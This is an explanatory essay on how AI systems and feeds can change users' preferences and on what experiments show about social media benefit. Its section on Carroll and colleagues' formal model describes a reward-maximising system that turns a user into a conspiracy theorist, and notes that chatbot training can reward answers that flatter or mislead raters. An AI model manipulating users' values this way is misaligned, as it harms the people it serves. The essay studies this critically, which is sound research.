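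Some critics reply that other people's testimony is enough. Prospective parents, for example, can ask parents. Their answers can help a childless person learn what parenthood is like, but parents judge it by values they gained by becoming parents, so the childless person still doesn't know whose values to use.

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, suggests that people facing such choices should treat themselves as a group of selves with different values, and choose as a group might. The University of Bristol's summary of the project explains the method, which takes a weighted average of the utilities of the different selves, much as one might pool the estimates of several climate scientists. For someone deciding whether to emigrate, with weight $w$ on the present self, the value of option $x$ is

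$$V(x) = w\,u_{\text{now}}(x) + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later},x}(x),$$

where $u_{\text{later},x}$ stands for the values the person will have after choosing $x$. Suppose the present self rates staying at 6 and leaving at 4, and the later self would rate staying at 6 after staying, or leaving at 9 after leaving. Staying is then worth 6 at any weight, and leaving is worth $9 - 5w$. So the person should go if $w$ is below 0.6.

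This sets out the choice clearly, but the answer depends on the weight given to each self, and the person's preferences can't determine that weight without assuming which self gets to choose it. Averaging also requires the ratings of different selves to be comparable. And if someone else can alter the later self, a fixed weight gives them an incentive to produce a self who gives high ratings.

Pettigrew discusses this last problem in connection with nudges. Thaler and Sunstein's test relies on people's own judgement of whether a nudge leaves them better off. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that when a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it only because of that change. Pettigrew proposes instead that the test require people to judge the nudge beneficial by their overall values both before and after it.

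### When the system can change the person

The designer of a feed or a chatbot has to choose which self's preferences count, because the designer has to write down an objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, what follows from each choice of objective.

They start from the Markov decision process, the usual description of a problem in which a system acts step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states", which include whatever affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions can change the person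 as well as the world:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Their main example is Bob. At each step, a system can either show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original views. He would score the two actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | +10 | −100 |
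| Bob's altered values | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, meaning that Bob's values at each moment score what happens at that moment. The first exposure gets −100 because Bob still has his original values. He is a conspiracy theorist from then on, and each later exposure gets +100. Over $H$ steps the totals are

$$\text{always influence: } -100 + 100(H-1), \qquad \text{do nothing: } 10H.$$

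With two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. With three steps the scores are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100. At every horizon above two, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him there, although his original self would want the system never to do this. The system can arrive at this policy by finding the actions with the highest total score, without aiming to change Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective, since users click according to what they want at the time.

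They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change in values is permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change, however much reward it loses at first. Shortening the horizon removes that incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will serve it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

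Replacing the original Bob's −100 for becoming a conspiracy theorist with a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later gains would not settle which Bob's preferences count. The altered Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep outbidding each other indefinitely. Comparing their scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both of them.

### Eight objectives

Two more examples show why no formula is likely to settle the matter. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once energised, she would want the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the feed should leave Bob alone. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet. His assistant could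 motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life.

The table gives the best policy under each of the eight objectives when Bob starts with his original values, Diana starts tired, and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Influence | Influence | Leave alone |
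| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
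| Myopic | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged | One set, picked in advance | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight, but it ignores every earlier objection. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

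Scoring everything by a person's initial values removes the reward for making them easier to satisfy, and it protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it locks him into those beliefs, and if he somehow recovered, the system would try to convert him back against his wishes at the time. Derek initially thinks being a poet is wonderful, so the system makes him one and keeps him at it, even though this changes his values and he hates every step.

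The natural shifts objective accounts for people changing anyway by using the values they would have had if the system had done nothing. Left alone, Derek would have kept his ambition, so he still ends up a miserable poet. The objective also doesn't count any benefit from helping people reach better values than they would have found by themselves, which is often what a teacher or therapist is for.

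The constrained version goes further and forbids any policy that alters how a person's values develop. This makes the system safe in all three cases because it does nothing, which is the only policy left in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine. A myopic system, which considers only the next step, can't plan to convert Bob for the sake of later rewards. But it will keep showing him conspiracy theories if he already believes them, it serves clickbait, and it is worse at anything that requires planning.

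Under the privileged objective, the designer picks one set of values as correct. The designer could get all three cases right by picking the values of the original Bob, the energised Diana and the Derek who knows what a poet's life is like. This is the old idea of informed preferences, and it has the same problem, which is that the designer must know which values are correct before writing the objective. Even the right values can reward influence that leads the person away from them, as Derek's ambition does.

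ParetoUD, like the constrained version, is an objective that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every set of values that the person could come to have rates it at least as high as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among these policies, the system chooses one that it can't improve according to one set of values without making it worse according to another. The condition generalises Pettigrew's test for nudges from two moments to every moment. It allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, and Carroll and colleagues show that each of the other seven objectives can violate the condition. But it gives every version a veto, including versions that only a badly behaved system would produce. Diana can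 veto her trainer when she is tired, and a language tutor would have to satisfy any self the pupil could become, including one who resents the lessons.

If the trainer should nudge Diana and the other two should be free of interference, only the privileged objective can produce that result, and it requires a separate judgement in each case. Bob's numbers and Diana's are identical, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. One could object that the description leaves out relevant facts, such as whether Diana signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant for a system that deals with all of a person's life. They also grant that their formalism can't directly express a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Adding such preferences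 might distinguish Bob from Diana, if she wants to become someone who likes exercise and he doesn't want to become someone who likes conspiracies.

Several of the objectives are also hard to apply in practice because they compare the system with one that does nothing, and a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

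### Governing the change

Kanwal and Tran build on this formalism and propose that designers should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that the changes stay coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and people endorse them on reflection. This seems to be the right goal, but it still faces the dilemma that Carroll and colleagues describe. Each condition requires a judgement about which changes are good, and the altered Bob might sincerely endorse his changes on reflection.

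Freezing a person's preferences at one moment is not a neutral alternative. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that AI alignment methods do this either by training towards a fixed set of values or by personalising a system to whatever it currently infers about the user. Neither method allows for later changes in the user or in society.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) shows how hard it can be to classify even a small change. Participants made moral judgements over several sessions. In two of the groups, they gradually relied on fewer of the features they were shown, and their judgements became more predictable. The answers alone don't show why. People may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a system should learn from the later answers, or they may have stopped thinking about all the information, in which case it should learn from the earlier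 ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, conclude that changing preferences can't serve as the target for an assistant with a broad role, and that designers should aim for the standards of a good assistant instead. People help friends, pupils and patients through large changes without a theory of changing selves, which gives Carroll and colleagues some hope. A human trainer unsure whether to push Diana can ask what she signed up for, remember how she felt about being pushed last month, and stop if she says no and means it.

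## How maximising engagement can lower users' welfare: a model

A company that runs a feed can't consult each user as a human trainer can, and relies mostly on what users do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that relying on behaviour can leave users worse off, even if the company wants only to benefit them and the feed never changes what they value.

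They compare the company to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host, meaning well, concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest eats those too, and goes home wishing they had eaten fewer. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it for the same reason would have been fine. The host can see which food is in the bowl, but a company choosing among millions of posts often can't tell which of them are like crisps.

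### A user with two decision-makers

The model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- **Value**, $v$, is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- **The outside option**, $W$, is what the user would have got from spending that time elsewhere.
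- **Span**, $q$, is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- **Moreishness**, $p$, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. The user then moves on to the next item automatically, without considering whether to leave.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase ends after each item with probability $1-q$, so it lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item is worth $v-W$ more than the alternative. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. Let $L$ be the average number of items in this phase. With probability $p$ the user watches one more item and is then back in the same position, so $L = p(1+L)$, which gives $L = p/(1-p)$. Each of these items costs the user $W$ in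 lost time. Adding the two phases gives the user's expected utility $S$ and expected session length $T$:

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If $S$ would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

If $p$ is zero, $S$ is $(v-W)$ times the session length. A company that can see only $T$ can then reasonably maximise it, because increasing span makes sessions longer and users better off.

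### Longer sessions, lower utility

Suppose $W=1$ and $q=0.9$. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish, first with value fixed at $v=2$, and then with value rising too, as $v=2+p$.

| Moreishness $p$ | Average session, if the user comes | Utility when $v=2$ | Utility when $v=2+p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.68 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
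| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 0.951 | 29.5 | Stays away | 0 |

With value fixed, every increase in moreishness lengthens sessions and makes the user worse off. The company sees sessions double from 10 items to 20 while utility, which it can't see, falls from 10 to 0. If moreishness increases any further, the user quits. This would baffle a company looking at its records, because its most engaged user has suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues think this user resembles the heavy users of real platforms who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

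The second case is probably more realistic, since content that is hard to stop watching is often also more enjoyable. At first the extra enjoyment outweighs the lost time. As $p$ rises, value increases at a rate of $1/(1-q)=10$ and lost time at a rate of $1/(1-p)^2$. These rates are equal at $p = 1-\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.68, where utility peaks. Engagement keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.95, where utility is zero. A company that banned all moreish content would also be making a mistake, since the user's utility is 14.7 at the peak and only 10 when nothing is moreish.

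Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour when the value of items to system 2 declines gradually over a session instead of disappearing all at once. The main difference is that session length no longer climbs smoothly but drops each time the user, anticipating the pull of system 1, decides to leave one item earlier.

### Why session data can't tell the difference

Value doesn't appear in the formula for $T$ at all, so it affects engagement only by determining whether the user comes. Span and moreishness do appear, but they have the same effect. A session's length is one plus two random waiting times, one governed by $q$ and the other by $p$, so swapping the two numbers leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. Here are two feeds with $v=3$ and $W=1$:

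| Feed | Span $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Average session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| Crisps | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

The company could not tell these feeds apart by session length, however many sessions it recorded. An experiment that compares two versions of a feed has the same weakness. If sessions are longer on the new version, users may be getting more of what they came for, or they may be finding it harder to leave.

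Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when system 1 plays no part. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap. A good short tutorial has $v=6$ and $q=0.5$, so the user watches two items and gains 10. A padded series has $v=1.5$ and $q=0.9$, so the user watches ten and gains 5. To maximise engagement, the company would offer the series. The user is right to watch it, because each part is better than leaving. But since they weren't offered the short tutorial, their choice shows only that they preferred the series to leaving.

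Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, then either it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value. The proof also suggests that engagement is safe to maximise when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value. For example, suppose that $p$ never exceeds 0.1, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best available feed has sessions of ten items. Their bound then implies that maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.2, from around 10. But the company can't confirm from session lengths that its content meets these conditions.

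### Evidence from surveys, departures and breaks

The company can use a small survey to find out which kind of feed it has, which it can't learn from the session data. Suppose it asks some users how worthwhile their last session was, and they answer accurately. In the model, sessions of 10 items on the salad feed are worth 9.3 on average, and sessions of 30 items are worth 38.7. On the crisps feed, the averages are 3.7 and −5.7. Once the company knows which kind of feed it has, it can decide how far to rely on engagement, so it needn't survey everyone.

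It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, and treat any extra time as a sign of moreishness. But minimising that extra time would be a poor goal, because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app, and because when value rises with moreishness, the user is best off with some moreishness.

The number of users also matters, because system 2 decides whether to visit. Suppose people's outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, with $v=2$ and $q=0.9$. When moreishness $p$ is 0, everyone comes and views 10 items on average. At $p=0.8$, the average session is 14 items and 93% of people still come. At $p=10/11$, it is 20 items, but half have left. A company that averages over its remaining users sees viewing rise steadily. A company that counts everybody sees 10, 13 and 10 items per person, so it can tell that too much moreishness reduces viewing. But total viewing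 still peaks at $p\approx0.77$, just before anyone leaves, and everyone would be better off at $p=0$.

Platforms can also use design features to test whether users are watching on impulse. Autoplay makes it less likely that system 2 regains control, so it raises $p$. If introducing it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A suggested break has the opposite effect, so if many users leave as soon as one appears, they were probably staying on impulse. In the model, a break is an item with low value, low moreishness and high span, and mixing it into a feed averages its parameters with those of the other items. Suppose one item in ten is a break with no value, no moreishness and a span of 1. In a feed with $v=2$ and $p=q=0.9$, this cuts the average session from 19 items to 15.4 and raises utility from 1 to 4.6.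 In a feed with $p=0.1$, the same breaks lower utility from 9.9 to 8.8.

The number of suggestions on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does rises to 67% with five thumbnails. More choice also helps system 2 find something good, so maximising engagement usually means showing more suggestions than is best for the user. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where the opposite happens, because users who fear being drawn in become pickier about staying.

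### Misread users and misaligned incentives

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave advertising out of their model, though people often blame it for the failings of social media because it pays companies for attention whether or not anyone benefits. Their company earns nothing from longer sessions and maximises them only because it takes them as a sign that users benefit. A charity that offered a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds would make the same mistake if it had only data on their activity. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that algorithms which learn from people's behaviour fail to reflect their preferences when psychological biases affect that behaviour.

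In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), by contrast, the harm comes from platforms' incentives. Platforms choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but users want to give it more attention once they have joined. When attention is scarce, more competition makes services more addictive, because each platform tries to take attention from its rivals. In that case, limits on usage may reduce addictiveness and benefit consumers.

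In the fixed-value example, a firm paid for every item viewed would also choose $p=10/11$, so the outcome alone doesn't show which problem a company has. Better data would help the well-meaning company, but the firm paid per view could measure its users' utility perfectly and still have no reason to act on it.

The model shows that misreading users is enough to cause harm, but not how much of the actual harm comes from misreading. Real companies know more about their users than the company in the model does. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that most recommenders optimise some form of engagement at their core but also use many other signals. If a company's surveys show that longer sessions leave people unhappy and it lengthens them anyway, misreading doesn't explain the harm.

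### Whose utility is it?

The model counts only system 2's utility. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the real ones. The results depend on this assumption, which critics of the inner rational agent reject. With $v=2$ and $p=0.8$, the user watches four items on average after system 2 has had enough, which lowers their utility by 4. If we counted a passing pleasure worth 0.5 from each of these items, the loss would be only 2. If the pleasure were worth more than 1, staying would be better than leaving, and more moreish content would benefit the user. The model is a much better fit for people who regret their long sessions than for people who watched longer than they planned and enjoyed it.

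Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model users' choices without making any claim about inner selves. They give each item an "enrichment", meaning whatever the user really wants from it, and a "temptation", and assume that people choose by a weighted average of the two. They also include what the user would do otherwise, which changes the advice. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

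Suppose a user weights enrichment and temptation equally, and a platform can recommend one of two films:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Drama | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 1 | 5 |

If the alternative is scrolling, a user who is recommended the documentary will scroll instead and get 1, but a user who is recommended the drama will watch it and get 5. If the alternative is revision, the drama is the wrong recommendation, because it draws the user away from something worth 9. So a tempting recommendation can be useful, depending on what it displaces. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform which knew all these numbers, and how likely each outside option was, would do best by recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment in that round, including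 the enrichment from the outside option if the user turns the item down.

Platforms don't know these numbers, so they have to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues use ratings to do this, assuming that people put more weight on enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. In tests on simulated data and on the MovieLens film ratings, their method outperformed recommenders that didn't account for temptation. The assumption is plausible, but it is another normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said can't be derived from behaviour.

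### Users who misjudge the feed or try to steer it

In the original model, users needn't know $p$, $q$ or $v$, but they must correctly estimate how much a visit will benefit them. This protects them, since they leave before utility falls below zero. If they estimate wrongly, the harm can be worse. Someone who thinks moreishness is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 visits because they expect a utility of 6 from a session of 14 items, but they get −9 from a session of 29.

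*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models users who don't forecast how much an app will benefit them. They are more likely to keep using it the better their past experiences have been, while the app's owner maximises revenue. Users who have left are harder to win back, which the model calls friction. Friction reduces revenue but can increase engagement, because the company has more reason to keep people satisfied, even if that reduces immediate revenue. Users can therefore put some pressure on a company without predicting anything, as long as they stay away from what has disappointed them. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, uses the same idea to estimate utility from when people come back. That works less well if a notification or a link from a friend brings them back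 on impulse.

Users can also try to train the algorithm. In Shirali (2025), *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a user gets a reward of $r_a$ from tempting content and a larger reward $r_b$ from better content, but most other users really do prefer the tempting kind, so the algorithm offers it by default. Refusing it costs $r_a$ now and brings $r_b$ later. If the user discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, refusing is worthwhile only if

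$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}.$$

The left side is roughly how many steps ahead the user looks. With rewards of 8 and 10, users must look more than five steps ahead. Those who don't will keep accepting the tempting content, and the algorithm will keep supplying it. A button for showing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If tempting content holds users twice as long and pressing the button reduces the user's reward by 1, the threshold falls to 3.5 steps. Shirali applies the same analysis to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps offering validation may prolong conversations while delaying progress, and a patient who wants something more useful has to turn that validation down.

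### Users who change

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users don't change over time, and note that moreishness is only part of addiction in Becker and Murphy's model. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) allows for one kind of change, a decline in users' interest with extended use. A company that wants long-term engagement may then itself benefit from suggesting a break.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, adapt the economic theory of addiction to records from two short-video datasets, one of which covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions. They model the utility of a video as

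$$aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCK,$$

where $C$ is a measure of time spent on the video and $K$ is a stock built up from earlier viewing in the session. They find that $w$ is positive, so earlier viewing raises the appeal of watching more, and they interpret this as addiction. But their measure of utility is the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. That is engagement under another name, so the result can't show whether people benefited. The "addiction" they estimate also lasts only five to seven minutes, which is closer to moreishness than to a smoker's habit.

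Slower changes could undermine the model's one safeguard, that users leave when they would be better off elsewhere. The user at $p=10/11$ gains nothing from the feed because their time is worth just as much elsewhere. Suppose that after a year of long sessions they have lost touch with friends and dropped a hobby, so their outside option falls from 1 to 0.5. The formula now gives a utility of $15-5=10$. As with the smoker's cigarettes, the utility is higher because giving up the feed has become worse, not because the feed has improved.

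## What experiments show about social media use and benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that people can keep using a feed that does them little good, but its numbers are invented. To find out how often this happens, researchers have paid people to use social media less, asked them which posts they wanted to see, and offered to switch off an app for all students at a university at once.

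### Paying people to use their phones less

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment tested for habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and for self-control problems, in which people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Economists define addiction as the combination of the two.

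To test for habits, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group spent 56 fewer minutes a day on the six apps than the control group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the gap was still 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes over the three weeks after that.

The experiment also tested whether people plan for their habits, as Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction assumes. Participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. A forward-looking person would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make it easier to earn the money later. Participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. But they cut down in advance by at most 12% of the amount the researchers' model implies for people who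 take full account of their habits. So they knew about the habit but mostly ignored it when deciding whether to pick up the phone. This weakens the argument that habitual use must be worthwhile because people allow for its later effects.

### Limits that people set for themselves

A commitment device lets people restrict their own later choices. In the same experiment, a randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day, and in most cases could not immediately override it. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that 89% of the group set limits, though nobody paid them to, and the original study found that 78% kept binding ones until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, a small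 amount but more than the zero expected from someone who thought they would follow their own plans.

Robert Sugden's objection also applies here, because a person's wish on Sunday to limit their use has no obvious authority over their wish on Monday to scroll. The experiment gives some reason to favour the limit. Participants with limits said their actual use had moved closer to their ideal, and they reported fewer problems such as losing sleep or having trouble putting the phone down. The effects were more positive for those who had said at the start they wanted to cut down. A sceptic could reply that surveys, like plans, only record what people think when they aren't looking at the app.

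A limit that can't be lifted may block an urgent message or lead people to give up on the tool, while one that can be lifted with a single tap does little. The researchers therefore randomly assigned participants to different versions. Some could extend a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend it at all. A short wait might help people who discount delayed rewards. Suppose scrolling is worth 10, an early night is worth 12, and the person multiplies any reward that isn't immediate by 0.7. The early night then counts for only 8.4, so the person scrolls. If they have to wait, and a few minutes are enough to make scrolling feel like a future reward, scrolling counts for only 7 and they choose the early night.

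The take-up figures probably overstate how many people would use such limits in everyday life. The surveys guided participants through setting them, whereas the limits built into most phones and apps are deep in menus and few people use them.

### How much use is unwanted?

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, but the study's best-known estimate attributes 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, to self-control problems. The estimate is larger because social media use is habit-forming. Someone who scrolls less today wants to scroll less tomorrow, so the reductions build up over a longer period than the experiment covered.

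The 31% estimate comes from a model that depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how demand responds to price. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which makes the estimate conservative, and most of their alternative assumptions gave larger effects. The effect also varied widely between people. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

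The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, studied at the start of the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. But the experiment included nobody under 18, and it predates much of the growth of short videos.

Even people who use social media too much can gain a lot from it. Suppose someone spends 155 minutes a day on it, 48 more than they would choose in advance, and the value of each extra minute, compared with the best alternative, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 107 minutes. The benefit of the first 107 minutes is then proportional to $107^2$, and the loss from the rest is proportional to $48^2$, which is about a fifth as much. This person would be better off if they stopped earlier, but much worse off without social media.

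Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. However, these studies usually measure what an app is worth to one person while everyone else keeps using it, which can differ greatly from what that person gains from the app's existence.

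### Feeling slightly better

Cutting down on social media seems to improve self-reported well-being a little. The group that received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. The effect of the limits was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants mainly reported that they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not clearly change.

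Trials in which people left a platform entirely give similar results. Allcott and colleagues found in a 2020 study that four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and in a 2025 study that five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05. The 2020 effect is between 25% and 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy and group training. That is a worthwhile gain for something free, but smaller than one would expect if these apps were seriously harming most adults.

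The direction of the effect is still a problem for anyone who measures benefit by choice. Users typically demand a substantial payment to give up a platform for a month, which suggests that leaving makes them worse off, yet those who leave report feeling slightly better on average. Perhaps they wrongly predict how they will feel, or perhaps they lose things that a well-being survey doesn't measure, such as news of their friends. The trials also can't show how people would feel if a platform didn't exist, because most participants' friends were still using it.

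### Apps that users would pay to switch off for everyone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students what they would want if they could leave TikTok or Instagram together. The study had three steps, described in a late manuscript of the article (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024). Users of either platform first said how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then answered the same question assuming that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate, for money. Finally, they considered a single decision to deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including their own. They could ask for a payment in return or offer to give one up to make it happen, and the researchers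 would pay the other students whatever they required.

The choices had real stakes because the researchers would make an offer to one student at each university, and that student's earlier answers would determine whether it went ahead. The collective shutdown would happen only if the researchers could recruit two thirds of the students at that university.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports the average results. A positive figure is the payment people required, and a negative one is what they would pay.

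| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves and everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| The user leaves after the other students have received offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students leave, users' answers | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participating students leave, non-users' answers included | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit the app alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. By the second measure, 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users put a negative value on the app. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product that they would rather did not exist.

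To see how both answers can be sincere, write $u(x,X)$ for a student's utility, where $x$ is 1 if the student uses the app and 0 if not, and $X$ is the share of others who use it. Set $u(0,0)$, the utility when nobody uses it, to zero. For a free app, the two measures of benefit are

$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1,X) - u(0,X), \qquad \text{market surplus} = u(1,X) - u(0,0).$$

If the answers are taken literally, the average user gets −24 from using TikTok along with everyone else and −79 from being the only one without it. Using it is $55 better than leaving alone and $24 worse than nobody having it. Compare this user with someone who simply enjoys the app:

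| | Uses it with everyone else | Leaves alone | Nobody uses it | Payment needed to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the app | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Feels trapped | −24 | −79 | 0 | 55 |

Both students will refuse $50 to leave the app but accept $60. An economist would never see them choose differently at any price, because a person acting alone can only choose between the first two columns. No individual can choose a world in which nobody uses the app, just as neither suspect in the prisoner's dilemma can choose for both to stay silent.

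Students can be caught in this trap without being impulsive or holding mistaken beliefs. A trapped student knows what they want and chooses it, because staying on the app is better for them than leaving alone. But this choice doesn't show that they benefit from the app's existence. A company could even increase its users' individual surplus by making life without its product worse. If non-users felt $10 worse off, every user would need another $10 to leave, though nobody would have gained anything.

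Of the students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something to have it switched off for others. If every participant counts equally, the averages in the table imply that non-users would have paid about $64 on average. Among users who wanted a shutdown, the most common reason given for still using the app was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Because the average value in the sample was only −$6, this difference could mean that the average Instagram user in the whole student population is glad that it exists. Also, 60% of TikTok users would have paid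 for a four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok, so some may have just wanted a break.

Students also had to believe that the collective shutdown might happen. The survey company's panel covered about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample, so it was unlikely to recruit two thirds of them. On average, participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave the app a more negative value, which suggests that doubt about the offer didn't produce the result.

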